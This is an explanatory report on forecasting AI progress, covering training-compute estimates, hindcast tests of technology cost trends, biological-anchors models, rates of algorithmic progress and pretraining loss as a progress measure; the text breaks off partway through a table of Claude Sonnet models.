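On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used considerably fewer. He wrote that outside estimates had typically been too high.

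The ceiling is low compared with the trend. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023, and at growth of 5× a year, the largest model would have used 10²⁶ by March 2024. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore used no more compute than the trend implied for the largest model two years earlier. The figure also includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

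Vladimir Nesov, who had published some of the outside estimates, explained in the same discussion how he might have gone wrong. He had inferred the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models partly from their price, by working out how large a model the company could run at a reasonable profit. He arrived at 650 billion active parameters and assumed 120 training tokens for each. The counting formula then gives

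6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

After the disclosure, he lowered the size to about 450 billion parameters and the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. These two modest changes together reduce the estimate by a factor of four. The number of parameters enters the formula twice, because a larger model is also trained on more text. OpenAI's error range of a factor of two to three applied to models whose designers had published the details, so it is too narrow for models whose size is a guess.

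Mistakes like this can change the slope of a trend line because they occur mostly at its recent end. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3, but outsiders have to guess the size of most of the leading models of 2026. Suppose the estimates for the newest models are four times too high and those from six years earlier are correct. Growth that appears to be 5× a year would then actually be 4×. The confidence intervals don't allow for this. Sevilla and colleagues, for example, multiplied each estimate by a random number between a half and two, which assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

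The 5× trend could still be right despite the disclosure, which concerns one company, because the trend follows only the five largest models at each point. If an overestimate had put a Claude model among those five, correcting it would replace that model with another. Kaplan's statement also covers only most of the year's models. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

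Another reason to doubt that the largest runs are still growing 5× a year is that in the second half of 2026, Epoch still listed the training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known. At 5× a year, the record should have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026. We can't tell from public data whether companies have completed runs that large without revealing enough for Epoch to estimate them, or whether the growth of the largest runs has slowed.

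Even a correct curve for the largest training runs would now be less useful for predicting what the best models can do. In 2024, Epoch called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities, and many forecasters have used it that way. Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with some models that used much less compute than the largest known run, and Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Forecasters can still use the compute curve to project demand for chips and electricity, but they need a second curve, for algorithmic efficiency, to project capabilities.

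Anthropic's training runs were modest even though it had plenty of compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilization, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, less than half a percent of a year's spending at the third-quarter rate. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected leading companies to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. Anthropic's spending did grow enormously, but most of it went to something other than the final training runs of these models. Inferring the size of those runs from its total spending would repeat the mistake people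 made with UUNET, when they mistook its network's capacity for its traffic.

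## Testing trend forecasts on past data

A curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. Researchers therefore test forecasting methods by hindcasting, which means picking a past year, forecasting from only the data up to that year, and comparing the forecast with what happened next. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They also worked out how large the errors should be, so other forecasters can put error bars on new projections.

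### How the hindcasts worked

Farmer and Lafond started with the first six years of each technology's cost record. They calculated the average yearly change, extended it from the sixth year for up to 20 years, and compared each forecast with the actual cost. Then they moved the six-year window forward by one year and repeated this until the record ended. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

Six years is very little data for a 20-year forecast. The test used such a short window because many records covered only 15 or 20 years, and a longer window would have left fewer forecasts to check.

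Long records supply a disproportionate share of the forecasts. Without a limit on the horizon, a record of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so a ten-year record gives 10 and a 38-year record gives 528. Even with the 20-year limit, the 79-year record for American milk accounts for about a fifth of the total. The results stayed much the same when Farmer and Lafond weighted every technology equally, and when they randomly dropped half of them.

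Forecasts for the same technology also overlap, so 6,391 forecasts provide much less evidence than 6,391 independent trials would. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of datasets in which costs followed their model exactly, each with the same number of technologies and years as the real one. They ran the same hindcasts on each and checked whether the real errors fell within the range of the simulated ones.

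### The random-walk model

The model describes how the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes from one year to the next:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and nₜ is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. For transistors, μ is −0.50 and K is 0.24. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by about 39% in an average year, which halved it every 1.4 years. In about two years out of three, the fall was between 23% and 52%.

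Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If a price drops 20% below its trend, someone who fits a line through all the data expects the price to return to the line. In a random walk, the drop is permanent, and the price continues from its new level at the old rate. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts made from the latest point were more accurate on average than forecasts from a fitted line, especially over short horizons.

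To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster multiplies the estimated drift by τ and adds it to today's value. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each shock has a variance of K², and independent variances add up, so τ years of shocks contribute K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any error in the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two contributions gives

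expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift exactly. The second comes from estimating the drift with limited data, and it grows faster as the horizon lengthens. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the period the data cover. With five yearly changes and a 20-year horizon, the shocks contribute 20 and the uncertain drift contributes 80.

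Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's K to combine results from very different technologies. A 10% miss is a large error for milk, whose K is 0.02, and a small one for transistors. Because they had to estimate K from the same few years, the expected squared error in these units is also larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for m = 5 and 1.06 for m = 37.

### Why the errors were larger than predicted

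Forecast errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate the formula implies, but the average squared error was roughly twice as large as predicted, so typical errors were about 1.4 times as large as predicted.

The formula treats each year's shock as independent of the last. In most of the records, however, a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another one. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting part of each shock, v, carry over into the next year:

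yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

With θ set to 0.63, a shock that raises the logarithm of cost by 0.10 this year adds another 0.063 next year, for a total of 0.163. The two parts always have the same sign, so the variance that builds up over the years is proportional to (1 + θ)², or 2.66. A forecaster who looks at yearly changes one at a time treats the parts as separate shocks and gets a variance proportional to 1 + θ², or 1.40. The first variance is 1.9 times the second, which accounts for the missing factor of two.

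The full formula for the expected squared error is

K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

With θ = 0, it reduces to the earlier one.

Some of this carry-over probably arises because many of the cost figures are yearly averages, and averaging makes successive changes look related even when the underlying shocks are independent. But averaging may not explain a θ as high as 0.63, which Farmer and Lafond chose because it matched the size of the errors. When they estimated θ from the individual records, the average was only about 0.25, and simulations with that value produced errors that were too small.

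The correction may therefore be compensating for other problems, such as occasional changes in a technology's trend. Farmer and Lafond said they could not tell whether their model was correctly specified. Their error bars are still useful because they match the errors people would have made in forecasting the 53 records, including errors caused by trend breaks. They will be too narrow for a technology whose trend changes more often or more sharply than the trends in those records did.

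### A ten-year forecast for transistors

The transistor record covers 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes. At a drift of −0.50 per year, the logarithm of cost falls by 5 in ten years, so the median forecast is for the cost of a transistor to fall by a factor of about 150 (e⁵).

For the uncertainty, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/37, or 12.7. The carry-over between years raises this to 22.9, and one standard deviation is

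0.24 × √22.9 ≈ 1.15

On the original scale, this is a factor of e^1.15, or about 3.2, in either direction. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that transistors become 47 to 470 times cheaper, and a 95% chance that they become about 16 to 1,400 times cheaper.

The same uncertainty looks much smaller when expressed in years. The logarithm of cost falls by 0.50 a year, so an error of 1.15 in the logarithm corresponds to 2.3 years of progress. The forecaster can expect transistors to become 150 times cheaper in ten years, give or take 2.3 years. Without the correction for carry-over, the error would have been a factor of 2.4 in cost, or 1.7 years.

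With only five yearly changes, one standard deviation rises to 1.71, a factor of 5.5 in cost or 3.4 years in the date. Even this is too small, because it assumes the forecaster already knows K.

The table applies the same formula to other technologies, using each one's full record.

| Technology | Years of data | Median fall in cost over ten years | One standard deviation in cost | One standard deviation in the date |
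|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 150× | 3.2× | 2.3 years |
| Hard disks | 20 | 330× | 5.3× | 2.9 years |
| DRAM memory chips | 37 | 90× | 6.2× | 4.1 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | 2.7× | 2.1× | 7.3 years |
| Primary aluminum | 40 | 1.2× | 1.5× | More than 15 years |

Aluminum's cost is the most predictable because it barely changes in ten years. But that slow trend also makes it hardest to predict when aluminum will reach a given cost, since a small error in cost corresponds to many years of progress. Hard disk costs fall much faster, so a forecaster could miss the cost by a factor of five and still be only three years off.

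The uncertainty in the date depends mainly on the ratio of K to the drift. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, and fitted the relationship

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|

For a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year, K is about equal to the drift. At the transistor's rate, K would be about 0.8 times the drift, so the date would be only slightly more certain even though progress is five times faster. The actual ratio for transistors is lower, about 0.5. Farmer and Lafond knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

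### The value of a longer record

Farmer and Lafond repeated the hindcasts with windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes, and the longest window gave the best forecasts. For a ten-year forecast, τ + τ²/m falls from 35 with 4 changes to about 16 with 16 changes, and the actual errors shrank roughly as the model implies.

This is evidence that the rates of improvement were fairly stable. If they had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse, and short windows would have done better. The test is weaker for longer windows, since fewer than a third of the records were long enough to go beyond 16 changes. Rates can also drift over much longer periods, as they did in the century-long records of computing. Farmer and Lafond suggest treating a constant rate as a reasonable approximation over 50 years or less.

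Measuring more often can't make up for a short record. The model's drift estimate is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. Switching from yearly to quarterly data adds points in the middle, which help measure the noise but don't change the drift estimate.

### Progress slower and faster than forecast

Over long horizons, costs fell slightly less than Farmer and Lafond's forecasts implied. This bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Longer forecasts showed some evidence of bias, but few technologies had records long enough to test them.

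A later test on energy technologies found the opposite bias. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* compared forecasts for six technologies, made from several starting years, with actual costs in 2019. The trend-based forecasts did better than the experts' forecasts, but all the methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. According to the study, this was probably because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the errors share a cause, and the six technologies count as fewer than six independent tests.

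Forecasts of solar power's cost have been far too cautious. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections that nine teams had made with models of the energy system. On average, the projections had the cost of installing solar systems falling 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had it falling by as much as 6%. It fell 15% a year. Extending the historical trend for solar modules, a fall of about 10% a year, would also have underestimated the decline, but by much less.

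Many of the energy models included a "floor cost", the lowest cost the modelers assumed solar power could ever reach. Actual costs had already fallen below several of these floors. The modelers had no evidence for where the decline would stop.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

In Farmer and Lafond's model, costs fall with time, whatever companies do. Economists call this a generalized form of Moore's law. The main alternative is Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building airplanes in 1936. It relates cost to x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever produced:

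cost = B × x^(−w)

Each time cumulative production doubles, cost falls by the same percentage. For solar modules, w is 0.38, so each doubling makes them 23% cheaper. The usual explanation is that companies learn by making things.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year and used it to forecast the years after. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based on yearly rather than cumulative production did worse over short horizons, which suggests that experience matters in addition to the scale of production.

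The analysis used 37,745 forecast errors. Nagy and colleagues report that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% a year. Converted back into costs, their figures mean that a typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, 50% after ten years and a factor of nearly three after twenty, so the forecasts got worse by much more than 2.5% a year. The differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas.

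The two laws perform so similarly because production has usually grown exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, Wright's law becomes

cost = constant × e^(−wgt)

This is Moore's law with a drift of −wg. For transistors, the growth rate of cumulative production, g, was 0.582 and w was 0.849. Their product, 0.494, is almost exactly the rate at which the cost fell.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the two laws again on 51 technologies, this time with the random-walk method. Wright's law was only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual figures for later production, which no real forecaster has. Anyone forecasting the cost in a particular year would have to predict production first, which adds another source of error.

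In the great majority of cases, Wright's and Moore's laws also missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. A forecaster would have learned very little from their agreement, because they agreed even when they were wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends comparing separate trends in AI, such as training compute and the length of tasks that AI can complete, and having more confidence when they converge. Convergence justifies more confidence only to the extent that the trends would go wrong for different reasons. Wright's and Moore's laws use the same cost record, and the production record that Wright's law uses in place of time rises almost as steadily as time, so the two laws are less independent than they look.

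Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up or slowed down. Doubling the growth rate of production would double the rate at which costs fall under Wright's law but make no difference under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues could not test this because their data contained too few technologies whose production had departed from exponential growth.

The Second World War provides a better test, because the US government ordered huge numbers of weapons for military reasons, not because they were getting cheaper. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) examined a large set of wartime production data and found that growing experience, the factor behind Wright's law, and general technological progress each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. A forecaster who extends a cost trend through a sharp change in spending should expect the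 trend to change, but by less than Wright's law alone would imply.

### Adding more variables

Farmer and Lafond thought forecasters could improve on their simple method by adding data on production, patents and research spending. But so far, adding variables has often made forecasts worse. One formula in the 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but with only 10 to 39 years of data for each technology, it was fitting noise, and its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped it from their statistical comparison.

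*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result from a much larger model. The study predicted the chance that the best level achieved in a technological capability would advance in a given year, and tested the predictions on data from 2005 to 2023. In most years, a model with four measures of past advances ranked the chances better than one that also had twenty measures of the products on the market. The larger model's high probabilities tended to be too high.

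More variables could still help if researchers had longer records. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, Baumgartner, Way and colleagues argue that unreliable forecasts often result from overfitting, selective use of data and arbitrary assumptions. A forecaster can guard against overfitting by checking whether each added variable improves forecasts of data the model hasn't seen.

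### From technology costs to training compute

These results apply to technologies that were getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster partway through a record would not have known whether the technology would end up among those 13, so hindcasts that exclude them make forecasting look somewhat easier than it is. According to Way and colleagues, the vast majority of technologies have shown no long-run decline in cost.

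Of the 53 technologies in the sample, 39 are chemicals or metals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Lafond and colleagues warn that the sample isn't representative because the records come from published studies of falling costs. Researchers are more likely to publish a cost curve that falls steadily.

None of the tests included the amount of compute used to train AI models. Among the curves that AI forecasters extend, the price-performance of chips is most like those in the tests, because it reflects the cost of a calculation. Training compute also depends on how much companies decide to spend, which makes it more like production. After some exploratory work on production, Farmer and Lafond thought it more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential. Their formula could therefore underestimate forecast errors for training compute, even with the right values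 for μ and K.

Tests on the spread of technologies may be a better guide to quantities that people choose to expand. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, compiled 120 histories of technologies whose use grew and then leveled off. Standard fitting methods tended to underestimate the ceiling, even after a technology had completed 30% of its growth, which agrees with simulations by Sandberg and colleagues. Wagenvoort developed a method that estimates the typical shape of the curve from past technologies and gives a range of outcomes with probabilities. In hindcasts, outcomes occurred about as often as the method predicted.

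The ranges can be very wide. For solar power in 2050, Wagenvoort's median forecast is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90% interval from 13,000 to 470,000. The top of the range is 36 times the bottom, even though solar power has decades of data behind it and has grown exponentially for most of that time.

Forecasters can't yet run a comparable test on training compute because its rapid growth is too recent. If they started with data from 2010 and based each forecast on six years of data, as Farmer and Lafond did, they could check only two ten-year forecasts by the end of 2026, and those two would cover almost the same years.

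## Models that combine several curves

Training compute has too short a record for long hindcasts, so forecasters often break it into parts whose histories or limits they know better. They project each part separately and then combine the projections into a range of dates, a method known as decomposition. For AI, the usual formula is

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

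Training compute is spending multiplied by operations per dollar. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a given level of performance needs than it did at a reference date. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, and its methods need a tenth of the compute that 2020 methods did, the model has an effective compute of 10²⁷ operations in 2020 terms.

Breaking a trend into parts helps only if the forecaster knows something about the parts that can't be seen in the total. Gordon Moore had such knowledge in 1975, when he saw that one of the three sources of growth in transistor counts was nearly used up. If a forecaster extends every part at its old rate, multiplying them together reproduces the old trend in the total.

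### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this type while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she estimated when someone could first afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She first estimated how many operations this would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody could measure that, so she used six reference points from biology, which she called anchors. She put the human brain at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 32, so learning as much as an adult would take about 10²⁴ operations, before adjustments. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations.

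The other four anchors lay mostly between these. Three assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and used trends in machine learning to estimate the computation needed to train it. They differed in how long the system had to act before getting feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. The fourth assumed a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts of computation would be enough.

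She then projected three curves:

- Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit.
- A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. This number would double every 2.5 years and eventually level off.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of US GDP.

The table works through a simplified version, with algorithms that halve the requirement every 2.5 years and no limits except the one on spending.

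| Year | Spending on one run | Operations per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Affordable effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4× | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 16× | 1.4 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 260× | 1.2 × 10³³ |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 4,100× | 8.6 × 10³⁵ |

The last step turns these amounts into probabilities. A forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance that TAI needs fewer than 1.2 × 10³³ operations would also put the chance that someone could afford it by 2040 at 30%. Cotra's median date was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

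Her forecast for physical compute has held up well so far. She projected spending of $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar for the largest training run in 2025, which implies 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ that year. But she expected compute to grow only about 1.9× a year after that.

Cotra seems to have been much further off on algorithms. She assumed the requirement would halve every 2.5 years, which is a gain of 1.3× a year. Later estimates for language models start at around 2× a year, and most are between 3× and 10×. At 3× a year, algorithms would have improved about 240-fold between 2020 and 2025, instead of fourfold. Her three curves together grow about 2.5× a year, so they would take more than four years to make up that 60-fold difference.

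### Can biology set the threshold?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, criticized the anchors themselves in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use their operations so differently that knowing how much computation one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He thought the true requirement depends on algorithms nobody has invented yet. He also pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines by around 2010.

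Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He argued that the model could still show that some dates were implausibly late. If a company can afford as much computation as evolution used, it's hard to argue that a lack of compute must keep transformative AI a century away.

This is a fair defense, but accepting it means accepting most of Yudkowsky's point about dates. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, which is more than 40 years of growth at 2.5× a year. With a threshold this uncertain, better data on chips and spending can't narrow the range of dates much.

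### Checking the curves against each other

Even without a threshold, projecting curves together can expose mistakes. For example, Epoch AI's growth rates for training costs and performance per dollar multiply to about the 5× a year it measures for training compute. If the product had been 10×, at least one of the three estimates would have been wrong. The check is weakened by the fact that the estimates aren't fully independent, since analysts often estimate a training run's cost and compute from the same information about chips and running time.

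The same comparison can show that two trends can't both continue. At 5× a year for training compute and 2.5× for new AI chips, a single run's share of the new supply doubles every year:

share after t years = starting share × (5 / 2.5)ᵗ

Suppose one run starts by needing 2% of the supply. It would need 4% a year later, 64% after five years and all of it after 5.6 years. At least one of the growth rates has to change by then. In practice it would change earlier, because companies also need chips for other work and compete with each other for them.

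| Largest share one run can take | Years if the share doubles annually | Years if training compute grows only 3.6× |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 5.6 | 10.7 |

The last column shows what would happen if training runs stopped getting longer, which would slow the growth of training compute to about 3.6× a year. Because one curve had reached its limit, the other two would meet later. A forecaster who studied each limit separately would miss this effect.

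When two curves conflict, a forecaster can't tell from the conflict alone which trend will change. Growth in training compute could slow, chip makers could speed up production, or companies could spread training over older chips as well as new ones. The 2% is also only an illustration. Still, the forecaster learns that the two trends can't both continue for ten years, which neither curve shows on its own.

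### How fast do algorithms improve?

Companies can still get better models if compute growth slows, as long as their algorithms keep improving. Algorithmic progress is the hardest of the curves to measure. Estimates reviewed by Epoch AI have error bars that run from 1.1× to 300× a year.

A common estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3× a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a large set of language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

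A later study replaced text prediction with a broad measure of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. No single benchmark works for long, because early models score close to 0% and later ones close to 100%. They therefore gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, chosen so that

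score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Model capability and benchmark difficulty can be measured on one scale, where a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Models that took different tests can be compared on this scale if enough other models link the tests by taking more than one of them. Ho and colleagues used this scale to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 6× a year.

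Much higher estimates come from studies of how quickly other developers match what the best models have already achieved. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts this catch-up progress at 16× to 60× a year.

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a developer can train a new model on the output of a stronger one (distillation). In an early case described by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance while using 3% of the compute. The catch-up rate is useful for predicting how soon a small company can match today's best model. It is far too high for predicting progress at the frontier, because distillation requires a stronger model that has already been trained.

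Estimates also differ because "algorithms" usually includes improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two by training small models with every combination of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year.

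This is much less than 3× a year, which would give about 730× over six years. One reason may be that the experiments covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out companies' private methods. Another may be that some innovations save more compute in larger runs. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, and that the main value of better designs has been to make huge training runs possible.

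*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study discussed by Epoch AI, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend lines to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000×, although the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸. Accounting for the size of the largest runs, the study estimates algorithmic progress at 2.23× a year.

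If gains depend on scale in this way, part of what analysts measure as algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs. Multiplying a compute curve by an independent algorithm curve would then overstate growth whenever compute slows. The 2024 study also assumed that all the companies that trained the models in its data had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this assumption could make the study's growth rate as much as nine times too high.

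The Epoch AI review gives a personal best guess of 10× a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The next table combines several of these rates with the growth in training compute.

| Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Years to grow 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2× | 10× | 3.0 |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 2.0 |
| 5× | 50× | 250× | 1.3 |
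| 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 3.4 |
| 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 2.6 |

A forecaster who expects compute growth to fall by half can still arrive at exactly the original date by assuming 6× instead of 3× for algorithmic progress, and the literature supports either value.

### What happens if compute slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats algorithmic progress as a result of compute instead of as a separate curve. It forecasts METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. METR measures this directly, so the forecast doesn't need a biological threshold.

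Their model begins with the assumption that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E. The speed of improvement is proportional to

A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

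growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

These are continuous growth rates, the logarithms of the yearly factors. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute, all three quantities grow in proportion to that total. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates. Whitfill and colleagues infer that a fixed ratio connects them:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

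If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon therefore takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

Assuming that algorithmic progress depends on compute changes a forecast substantially. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, and the growth rate of compute then halves on a log scale, to 2.2× a year. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing 3× a year, effective compute grows 6.7× a year and takes 3.6 years to grow a thousandfold. If the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency halves too, effective compute grows 3.9× a year and takes 5.1 years.

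For their main example, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which imply slower growth from about 2028. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that the price of computing would keep falling as before. This moved the projected date for AI to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

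A slowdown in growth delays more distant milestones longer because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. Suppose growth falls to a third of its old rate in 2028. A milestone due in 2029 then arrives in 2031, two years late, but one due in 2031 arrives in 2037, six years late.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms but differ in compute, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after they corrected for models trained with an inefficient mix of size and data. The line flattened slightly for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

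The test also doesn't check the most important assumption, which is that experiments limit algorithmic progress. The long delays depend on that assumption, but the test supports only a link between training compute and the time horizon when algorithms stay the same. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other, so the past data would look the same if a steadily growing number of researchers had driven the improvement.

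If research labor also matters, the forecast still holds as long as labor slows along with compute. It fails if AI systems do enough of the research to speed up algorithmic progress without extra computing power. The researchers assume this possibility, known as a software-only singularity, won't happen. Their dates are therefore best read as estimates of how late these milestones would be if compute slowed and AI couldn't make up for it.

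Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which casts doubt on the simplifying assumption that training and experiments take fixed shares of total compute. The disclosure doesn't refute the forecasting model, because the company also spent heavily on compute outside its final training runs, and some of that spending may have gone to experiments that improved its algorithms.

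### Pretraining loss and capability

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic discussed pretraining loss as a measure of AI progress. Pretraining loss reflects compute, data and algorithms all at once, so it combines their curves without anyone having to estimate each one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers use it to compare their progress.

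Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of e^1.39, or 4, which means it was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

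*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), and newer models have gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

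He wanted companies to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He agreed that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected that it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows.

His examples, reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, compare loss with an index of general capability.

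| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
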